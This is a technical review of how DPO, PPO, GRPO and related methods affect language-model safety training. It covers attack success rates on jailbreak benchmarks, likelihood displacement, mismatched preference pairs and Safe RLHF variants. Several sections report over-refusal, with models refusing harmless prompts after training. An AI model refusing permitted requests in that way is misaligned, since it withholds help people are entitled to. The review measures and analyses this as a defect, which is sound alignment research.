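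The next step was to remove the pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Xu's labelling rule marks the less harmful response as chosen, so a vague phishing template can be chosen over a complete phishing email, and DPO may then make the template more common. Removing these pairs raised safety by 9 points and made the model much more helpful.

Also removing the pairs in which both responses were safe left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Safety rose by another 15 points, but helpfulness fell below its starting level. The drop is unsurprising because the removed pairs were the only ones in which a response was preferred for being more helpful.

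The runs on fresh samples started from the same fine-tuned model. This model generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the model on the labelled responses. Each later round repeated these steps with the newest model, which also became the reference policy. These runs therefore changed the source of the responses, the labeller and the reference policy at the same time.

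Every DPO run used the same loss, yet the safety rate ranged from 55.4 to 99.9 per cent, which suggests that the data was the main problem. These results are weaker evidence for sampling, because the three changes that involved no sampling closed 40.4 of the 44.1 points between DPO and PPO. Most of the gap came from preference pairs that didn't suit the model or had confusing labels.

Still, PPO reached 99.5 per cent without any of these repairs. One plausible reason is that a reward model trained to rank one harmful answer above another can still score a refusal above both. When PPO samples a refusal, it trains on that score, whereas offline DPO trains only on the two harmful answers.

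No DPO run matched PPO on safety and helpfulness together. When only the pairs with two unsafe responses were removed, DPO was more helpful than the first PPO run but gave harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the prompts. After four rounds on fresh samples, it was very safe but much less helpful than PPO. The older Llama-1-7B showed the same pattern. Its responses were safe 93.1 per cent of the time with DPO, 100 per cent with DPO on fresh samples and 98.6 per cent with PPO, but only PPO scored above Beaver on helpfulness. Compute wasn't equal, since PPO generated responses throughout training and needed a reward model and a value model.

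Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 170,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On an independent reward model, offline DPO scored 0.611, DPO on fresh samples scored 0.678 and PPO scored 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to offline DPO's in 42 per cent of cases and offline DPO's in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. PPO used larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly moving reference policy, but it still scored 0.706 without them, so this tuning doesn't explain its lead here. The reward model's score combines helpfulness with harmlessness and isn't a safety rate.

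In code generation, by contrast, DPO did badly even with fresh samples. On the competition problems of CodeContest, PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while DPO on fresh samples lowered it to 3.2 per cent, although the test cases gave almost perfect feedback.

### Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used safety data much like Xu's most heavily filtered set. They took 10,796 examples with one safe and one unsafe response from PKU-SafeRLHF, a newer dataset from SafeRLHF's creators, and mixed in general instruction data. The paper appeared at an EACL conference workshop in March 2026, but the study used the original LLaMA-7B from 2023.

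The comparison covered DPO, PPO and two relatives of DPO that also learn from stored responses. KTO needs only a good or bad mark for each response, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT and needs no reference policy. The comparison also included best-of-16, which drew 16 responses from the SFT model and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on safety 98.4 per cent of the time. The figures below are the percentages of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer at a sampling temperature of 1.

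| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |

DPO was the safest method on two of the three sets of questions, and PPO was narrowly the safest on the third. None of the training data came from BeaverTails or DataAdvisor, so DPO's result wasn't only due to fitting questions it had seen. Both methods rarely refused harmless requests.

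Results differ more among the offline methods than between DPO and PPO. On DataAdvisor, the results for DPO, KTO and ORPO ranged from 2.4 to 45.8 per cent. The choice of loss evidently can matter a great deal for safety, even when the methods train on the same stored responses.

Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO, but only to choose among responses from the unchanged SFT model. Nearly three quarters of its answers on DataAdvisor were harmful, compared with 2 per cent for PPO. Choosing among the SFT model's responses was clearly not enough, whereas PPO could make refusals more common in one batch and then learn from the next.

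PPO might have been safer with other settings. Janiak and colleagues kept its KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point, and they didn't compare the methods at equal divergence. The methods also used different amounts of compute. Each made five passes over its data, but PPO also had to generate responses and needed a reward model.

### How does a separate safety cost enter training?

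A single preference label has to combine helpfulness and safety, as Xu's labelling rule did. The alternative is to keep them apart. Safe RLHF, which SafeRLHF's creators developed in 2023, fits a reward model to labels for helpfulness and a *cost model* to labels for harm. A response with a cost $c(x,y)$ above zero counts as unsafe. Ideally the policy would never give such a response, but that is hard to enforce, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead:

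$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)]\le 0$$

PPO then maximises the combined score $r-\lambda c$, where the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalised. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average $c$ is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give seriously harmful answers. If 19 refusals each have a cost of −1 and one usable phishing email has a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which is within the limit, although 5 per cent of the answers are harmful.

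Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter condition and build it into DPO. They treat every unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity. The optimal policy then gives it no probability at all, and any safe response always beats it. No cost model is necessary, because a label that marks each stored response as safe or unsafe is enough to edit the pairs:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
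- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

SafeDPO also adds a margin $\Delta$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, whose loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)-\Delta\big)$$

With $\Delta$ at 10, DPO's weight on such a pair starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 only when $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios reaches 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the ideal gap for these pairs is already infinite. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the objective.

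However, the proof doesn't remove the weakness of offline training. SafeDPO deliberately assumes that safe responses are always preferred to unsafe ones. Under the same condition, DPO achieved a perfect loss but produced a bad policy in Xu's three-response example.

SafeDPO and Safe RLHF scored about the same on safety and helpfulness when human annotators rated their responses. Kim and colleagues trained both from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model on about 27,000 SafeRLHF entries. SafeDPO used the stored responses, while Safe RLHF used PPO on its own samples with a reward model and a cost model, so their compute wasn't equal. Five annotators rated two responses to each of 100 questions. The safety scores were 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF, a difference of about two responses in 200, and the helpfulness scores were 0.499 and 0.497.

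The methods differed more clearly on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. GPT-5.1 judged all of SafeDPO's answers to the unsafe prompts harmless, compared with 84.5 per cent of Safe RLHF's. But SafeDPO refused 12.4 per cent of the harmless prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 3.2 per cent.

In the same test, changing DPO's labels made much more difference than replacing DPO with Safe RLHF. Ordinary DPO, trained on labels for which response was more helpful, gave harmless answers to 14.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts. Deleting pairs whose preferred response was unsafe raised this to only 26.5 per cent, while using labels for which response was safer raised it by 67 points, to 81.5 per cent. Replacing safety-labelled DPO with Safe RLHF added only 3 more points.

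When its margin is zero, SafeDPO trains on the same kind of data that Xu's rule leaves after removing pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Xu's DPO model trained on such data gave safe responses 80.8 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues report a rate of about 97 per cent for SafeDPO on SafeRLHF's test questions, and a high rate even without the margin. They used a different starting model and a different judge, so the gap is weak evidence about the margin's effect, but it shows how much safety rates can vary between set-ups.

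### Safety as a second stage of DPO

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost but replaces its reward and cost models with two rounds of DPO. The first round trains a helpful policy $\pi_h$ on the helpfulness labels. The second round uses the safety labels, and the implicit reward of $\pi_h$ replaces $r$.

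The derivation follows DPO's. If $\pi$ is optimal for the combined score $r-\lambda c$, then, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$c(x,y)=\frac1\lambda\big(r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big)$$

Putting this cost into the Bradley-Terry model for the safety labels, with $\beta\,\ell_{\pi_h}$ in place of $r$, gives a loss in which the original reference policy cancels. With $y_s$ for the safer response and $y_u$ for the less safe one, it is

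$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_h(y_s\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_h(y_u\mid x)}\Big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary DPO on the safety pairs, with the helpful policy as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. With a larger $\lambda$, which penalises harm more, training on the safety labels can move the policy further from $\pi_h$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 2, the effective $\beta$ is 0.05. According to *BSO*, an earlier method called SACPO also trains for helpfulness first and safety second. Other versions of DPO instead compute a combined score for each response and use it to relabel the pairs.

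The full primal-dual method also adjusts $\lambda$ during training. This requires sampling answers from the current policy and estimating how harmful they are, so the method isn't completely offline. The responses in the loss still come from the stored pairs.

Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and scored it with a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF team. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test questions, it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than nearly all the other methods, including SafeDPO, but did worse than Beaver-v3, a released Safe RLHF model. Beaver-v3 had the advantage of more compute. Safe RLHF trains three models and, according to Du and colleagues, can't run on the single 96-gigabyte GPU that was enough for their basic version. The scoring may also have favoured Beaver-v3, since the same team made the reward and cost models. On TruthfulQA, a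 set of questions that invite common falsehoods, the primal-dual method scored best.

Safe RLHF, which uses PPO with separate reward and cost models, beat one DPO method and tied with another in human ratings. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sampling, because Safe RLHF also differs from the DPO methods in its loss and its use of those separate models.

### One loss, with and without the model's own samples

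*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of sampling, although it does not use preference training. It addresses a common weakness of language models: they refuse dangerous requests in English but often answer them in languages with less training data, such as Javanese.

The method uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali, which makes it more likely to refuse. Training uses no reward model or preference labels. It moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of the teacher, which stays frozen.

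The student writes the responses in the on-policy version, and the teacher writes them in the off-policy version. Both versions use the same loss, and their compute should be similar because both generate responses and run the student and teacher copies. Only the on-policy version trains on the harmful answers that the student gives. At each token of such an answer, the teacher's probabilities indicate how the teacher would have continued.

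Qin and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on requests in four languages and tested them in ten. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, on two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | MultiJail: off-policy | MultiJail: on-policy | PKU-SafeRLHF: off-policy | PKU-SafeRLHF: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.41 | 5.94 | 10.98 | 6.04 |
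| Qwen-3-8B | 9.90 | 10.04 | 6.54 | 7.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 8.86 | 2.48 | 9.96 | 3.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.92 | 2.03 | 1.22 | 1.78 |

On-policy training was safer in five of the eight comparisons. Its rate was more than 4 points lower in four comparisons and never more than about 1 point higher. These runs gave extra weight to tokens on which the teacher was confident and the student disagreed. Without that weighting, on-policy training was safer in six of the eight.

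The Qwen-3-8B result is harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues count an invalid answer as a successful attack, and this model writes Swahili poorly. Its off-policy version had an attack success rate of 63.81 per cent in Swahili on MultiJail, but only 6.67 percentage points of that came from unsafe answers and the rest from invalid text. Most of the on-policy version's apparent disadvantage comes from Swahili. Without that language, its attack success rate would be 3.6 per cent on MultiJail, compared with 3.9 per cent for the off-policy version, and 1.6 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 1.4 per cent.

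This is good evidence that a model's own samples can make safety training more effective with the loss held fixed. It is less certain that DPO would benefit as much, because the teacher here provides feedback on every token of a response, while DPO uses only one preference label for each pair of responses.

### DPO and GRPO on safety data

Few studies directly compare GRPO with DPO for safety. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trained models of three sizes with GRPO and improved their safety scores, but the project lacked the resources for a full comparison with PPO or DPO.

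*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. The training data came from *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method that fine-tunes a model on safe responses it generated itself. GRPO trained the model on its own samples, scored by ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Llama-Guard-3 classified the answers to three sets of harmful prompts, and a separate classifier measured over-refusal on XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

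| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 19.57 |
| DPO | 31.89 | 2.88 | 34.90 | 2.00 | 17.92 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 | 15.52 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.24 | 1.89 | 23.24 | 1.60 | 12.49 |
| ThinkSafe (SFT only) | 9.14 | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 4.50 |

GRPO was safer than DPO on all three sets of harmful prompts, with the same rate of over-refusal. We can't tell whether sampling caused the difference, because the loss also differed and the main paper doesn't specify who wrote DPO's preference pairs. The two methods also probably used different amounts of compute, since GRPO had to generate a group of responses for every prompt.

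Both methods improved the model only modestly. Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's difficulty to prompts for which it samples no safe answer. In their preliminary runs, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe, so GRPO had no safe response to reinforce in those groups.

ThinkSafe did far better on this model with plain imitation. It trained the model offline on stored responses that the model had written itself, all of them safe. This avoids both the mismatch that hurt Xu's first DPO run and GRPO's lack of safe samples.

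The ranking varies by model, though. GRPO had a lower average error than ThinkSafe on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 24.69 per cent against 29.46 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16.12 against 19.09 for the 8-billion one. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO training raised the average error, mainly because harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8.31 to 31.95 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, combines the two approaches by running GRPO on the model's samples and training the model to imitate a stored safe response to each harmful prompt. It also changes the reward and the KL penalty. On Qwen3-8B, Beacon reduced the average error to 1.88 per cent. In a further test with four automated attack methods, the average attack success rate was 1.33 per cent for Beacon, 6.58 per cent for ThinkSafe and 11.75 per cent for GRPO alone.

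## When does DPO on safety data make a model less safe?

Xu's runs showed that the safety of a DPO model depends heavily on its preference pairs. If the chosen and rejected responses differ in an obvious but irrelevant way, such as who wrote them, DPO can reach a very low loss without teaching the model much about safety. If the two responses are too alike, DPO can make both less likely, and the model may start to comply with requests it used to refuse.

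### Pairs with two different authors

A common shortcut for building safety pairs is to use a stronger model's answer as the chosen response and the trained model's own answer as the rejected one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with several others on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on response pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. Only the responses differed between runs.

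The researchers tested the finished models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from SafeRLHF | Model's own | 64 | 56.5 |
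| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own | 56 | 53.8 |
| A larger open model's answer | Model's own | 50 | 54.8 |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 26 | 28.3 |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 30 | 22.2 |
| Human-preferred answer from SafeRLHF | The other SafeRLHF answer | 27 | 25.7 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16 | 14.3 |

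For all six models, the three recipes that paired another author's answer with the model's own gave the worst results. General ability showed no such pattern. When Wang and colleagues used the same recipes to build pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of chat answer comparisons, each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning tests varied by at most 2 points between recipes.

A mismatch between the two responses in a pair seems to do more harm than off-policy data as such, which can't explain these results alone. Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 27 per cent with the original SafeRLHF pairs, in which other models wrote both responses. Replacing the rejected response with the model's own answer brought the data closer to the policy, but the rate rose to 64 per cent. It rose by at least 27 points in all six models.

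### What did the models learn from mismatched pairs?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned a shortcut. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. When the model had written both responses, the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped considerably.

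Accordingly, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps on pairs with GPT-4o's answers, whereas it fell slowly on the model's own pairs. At a loss of 0.01, a pair's weight in the gradient is also only about 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing more from it. If the model reached that loss by picking up differences in style, it will learn little about phishing from the pair from then on.

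Attack success was lowest when pairs were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the two responses in a pair are almost indistinguishable, the difference in safety is too weak or inconsistent to learn from.

They couldn't identify the shortcut itself. Starting from pairs of human-preferred answers and the model's own, with an attack success rate of 51 per cent, they tried three repairs:

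- Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses gave 49 per cent.
- Removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list markers, gave 60 per cent.
- Keeping only pairs whose two responses GPT-4 rated as equally relevant gave 53 per cent.

With 100 prompts, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these is a clear change.

Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. The shortcut recipe marks the model's own answer as rejected without checking it. After SFT on 50,000 safety examples, some of those answers were probably refusals, and DPO would then have trained the model away from refusing. In the pooled and self-generated datasets, which gave better results, a reward model had compared the responses.

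*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. Its training pairs also preferred other models' safe answers over the trained model's own, but included the model's own answers only when they were unsafe. With about 2,000 training samples, DPO reduced the attack success rates of four Llama and Qwen models by 10 to 30 per cent, including on topics and styles of attack that were not in the training data. Pairs whose answers come from different models can evidently work when the labels are right. However, these were finished chat models, while Wang's were base models that had only been through SFT, so the labels weren't the only difference.

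Wang's ranking of the better datasets is less certain than its finding that the shortcut fails. A second measure counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the pool of eleven models was the safest or joint-safest source for all six models. Llama-2-7B trained on its own answers had an attack success rate of 66 per cent by keyword matching and 10 per cent when GPT-4o judged the answers. Keyword matching can miss a refusal with unusual wording, but GPT-4o may have been too strict in some cases. It gave the worst score to an answer that listed what a hacking script should do but contained no code.

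The experiment also compares the DPO models only with one another, not with the SFT models they started from, so it shows which pairs work badly but not whether DPO made any model less safe.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

DPO can make a refusal less likely even when every label is correct. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen refusal by 2 and that of the rejected phishing email by 12. The loss starts at 0.693 and becomes

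$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times(-2)-0.1\times(-12)\big)=-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$$

The loss has more than halved, but the refusal is now about seven times less likely. If the refusal started with a probability of 0.4 and the email with 0.2, the refusal's probability falls to 0.05 and the email's to almost zero. The combined probability of all other responses rises from 0.4 to 0.95. The loss would also be 0.313 if the log-probability of the refusal had risen by 0.5 and that of the email had fallen by 9.5, because only the difference between the two changes affects the loss, and it is 10 in both cases.

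Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in probability *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as a politer refusal, and they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Song's examples showed that a fall can accompany an improvement, when the probability moves to a better response outside the data.

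The DPO loss makes it easier to lower the probability of the rejected response than to raise that of the chosen one. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability has size $\beta w$ divided by that probability, where $w$ is the pair's weight. If the refusal is ten times as likely as the email, the derivative for the email is ten times as large. *Stable Preference Optimization* cites a 2024 analysis that found that DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected responses first and depends strongly on the SFT model it starts from.

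### Why do similar responses cause trouble?

Razin and colleagues first produced displacement in a simple setting. They used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked it to answer a statement with one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. This reversal was temporary, and by step 25 the probability had moved mainly to versions of "no" that begin with a space.

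To pick the next token, a language model represents the text so far as a vector and gives high scores to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. A DPO step moves the text's vector along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected one's. Suppose the first coordinate stands for denial and the second for emphasis, and the chosen token is "No" at (1, 1) and the rejected one is "Never" at (1, 3). The difference is (0, −2), which has no denial component. The step therefore favours mild words over emphatic ones whether or not they express denial, and "Yes" at (−1, 1) gains as much as "Nope" at (1, 1).

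For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's internal vectors, which they call the CHES score. If $s_c$ is the sum of the vectors that the model computes as it reads the chosen response token by token, and $s_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response, then

$$\text{CHES}=s_c\cdot s_r-\lVert s_c\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores, and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the fall.

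### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The same study then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every request. A judge model marked refusals as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties. Refusal was the only training goal, so the models didn't have to balance it against helpfulness.

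DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on prompts outside the training set. Both models already refused often, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers in the preference pair were refusals. Each of these pairs trained the model against one refusal and towards another, much like "No" against "Never". Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs without a refusal.

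The models had written these pairs themselves just before training, so the data were on-policy at the first step. Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on answers written by various other models and labelled by human raters. This raised the probability of the chosen responses and caused no loss of refusals. Off-policy pairs with a clear contrast between the two responses were therefore safer to train on than the model's own pairs, which lacked that contrast.

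Wang's results seem to point the other way, since training on the model's own answers gave the safest results. This is likely because the two answers in each of Wang's pairs differed more. Wang's base models had been through only SFT, and the reward model picked the best and worst of several answers, whereas Razin's chat models wrote only two answers and often refused both times. As with GRPO's groups, a larger batch is more likely to include both a refusal and a harmful answer. If a model refuses a request 85 per cent of the time, two samples include both about 26 per cent of the time, and eight samples about 73 per cent.

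Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models, and they don't claim that displacement is always catastrophic. Later papers disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also attributes the problem to pairs with similar responses, for which the preference is weak or ambiguous. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes it to DPO's implicit reward, which isn't normalised to account for responses outside the pair.

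Displacement can also accompany over-refusal. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models on PKU-SafeRLHF after SFT. DPO and SafeDPO produced some of the lowest attack success rates in the comparison, but they also increased over-refusal and made ordinary answers worse. On Gemma-2, both methods sharply lowered the probability of the chosen responses. This may differ from Razin's result because many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the lost probability could go to blunter refusals. A fall in the probability of chosen responses therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become less safe, but it is a reason to check what the model now writes.

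### Losing refusals to ordinary chat data

A model can also lose refusals when the preference data are unrelated to safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) ran SFT that included refusals on several versions of OLMo-2-1B, then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which mostly favour helpful answers. The versions differed only in the last text they were trained on before SFT.

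After SFT, the models refused almost 90 per cent of harmful requests on average across three benchmarks. DPO cut this rate by 38 percentage points in a version with no extra training text, by 32 points in the version whose extra text ended with web pages, and by 24 points in the version whose extra text ended with safety material, such as harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. This last version had started from about the same refusal rate as the others. Most of the benefit of the safety material disappeared when other web text followed it.

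Sampling from the current policy didn't prevent such losses. Lu and colleagues also trained two of these versions with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusals fell by 17 points in the web-page version and by 6 in the safety-text version. The DPO and GRPO runs used different training data and tasks, so their figures don't show which method erodes refusals more. In both cases, the training signal didn't reward refusing, so it did nothing to preserve refusals.

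These losses may be smaller in more capable models. The main experiments branched off after only about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. A model branched off after 4 trillion tokens still refused 99.7 per cent of AdvBench requests and 85 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest after DPO. A small model that fails to refuse may also give a useless answer rather than a harmful one. Lu and colleagues found that the safety text preserved refusals, including refusals of harmless requests, but had at most a weak effect on how harmful the answers were.

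### What a single refusal rate can hide

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. After SFT, they applied DPO using 10,000 harmful prompts, for which the chosen response was a refusal, and 10,000 harmless prompts, for which it was a helpful answer. The table shows refusal rates in per cent for the four models that allow a direct comparison.

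| Model | Harmful prompts: SFT | Harmful prompts: DPO | Harmless prompts: SFT | Harmless prompts: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3 | 88.1 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8 | 86.1 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4 | 89.5 | 18.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8 | 96.2 | 22.0 | 31.3 |

The same recipe made three models refuse fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, and made the fourth refuse more of both. For the two Qwen models, the change would look like a loss of safety if measured only on harmful prompts, and like an improvement if measured only on harmless ones. Each DPO figure comes from a single run, and the results were unstable. In another version of the recipe, two Llama runs whose training files were arranged differently refused 29.5 and 74.8 per cent of harmless prompts.

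The rates of safe answers and false refusals can mislead, even together, if nobody reads the answers. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety pairs in Hausa, a West African language. A Gemini model judged whether answers to 500 harmful prompts were safe and scored how well they were written from 0 to 1. It also checked answers to 200 harmless prompts for false refusals.

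| Training | Harmful prompts: judged safe (%) | Harmless prompts: false refusals (%) | Writing score on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.6 | 0.021 |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 100 | 40.5 | 0.238 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 0.023 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 100 | 24.5 | 0.350 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to write refusals from SFT and when to use them from DPO. By this account, the refusals became well targeted but poorly written because the DPO loss compares two responses and does not require either to be fluent.

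However, the DPO models scored almost the same as the untrained model on every measure. In the paper's examples, both the DPO and untrained models respond to a question about shoplifting with garbled text about the shop instead of refusing. The judge's instructions allowed it to count such text as safe because it contains nothing harmful. It is therefore at least as likely that DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, and that the rate of false refusals was low because the model rarely refused at all.

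The 7,000 additional examples, machine-translated without human correction, improved SFT but hardly changed the DPO results. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the small effect on DPO to pairs in which both responses were safe and differed only in quality, so the model could learn little from them about when to refuse.

### Repairs within offline DPO

The most direct fix is to choose pairs whose responses clearly differ in safety. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because long rejected responses inflate the score. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but with more than that, DPO again reduced refusals. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers, so a developer could get much of the benefit by labelling each response as a refusal or a harmful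 answer and keeping the pairs with one of each. Xu's filtered runs showed that this can reduce helpfulness unless other data train the model to be helpful.

Another repair adds an SFT term to the loss, which penalises any fall in the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

In the worked example, the DPO loss fell by 0.380 while the log-probability of the refusal fell by 2. The extra term would rise by $2\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ were above 0.19, the total loss would rise and training would no longer favour that change. In Razin's experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates further. The extra term also makes the model imitate every chosen response, including the vague phishing template in a pair where both answers are harmful.

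Cherednichenko and Klypa changed the loss more thoroughly. Suan minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y)\Big)$$

The first term has almost no effect on a pair once the chosen response is much more likely than the rejected one. With $\tau$ at 1, the weight on a pair is 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.002 when the chosen one is 150 times as likely. DPO's weight starts at 0.5 in both cases, because it depends only on changes from the reference policy. The second term grows when either response's probability moves away from its reference value, so lowering both probabilities together is now penalised.

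Suan came close to DPO's attack success rates, with less over-refusal and better answers to ordinary requests. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned it but ran the other methods with published default settings. They also didn't test it against jailbreaks or compare it with PPO or GRPO. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, avoided over-refusal in the same tests but improved safety only slightly.

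Ordinary training settings matter too. In the Suan experiments, lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 ruined the quality of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1 model, so its attack success rate was no longer informative. In Lu's experiments, lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ preserved more refusals during general chat training.

### Signs to watch for

Developers can find some problems before training. If a simple classifier separates chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, they should check whether it is detecting who or what wrote each response rather than whether the response is safe. They should also count how many pairs contain two refusals or two harmful answers, and check that the rejected responses aren't refusals of harmful requests.

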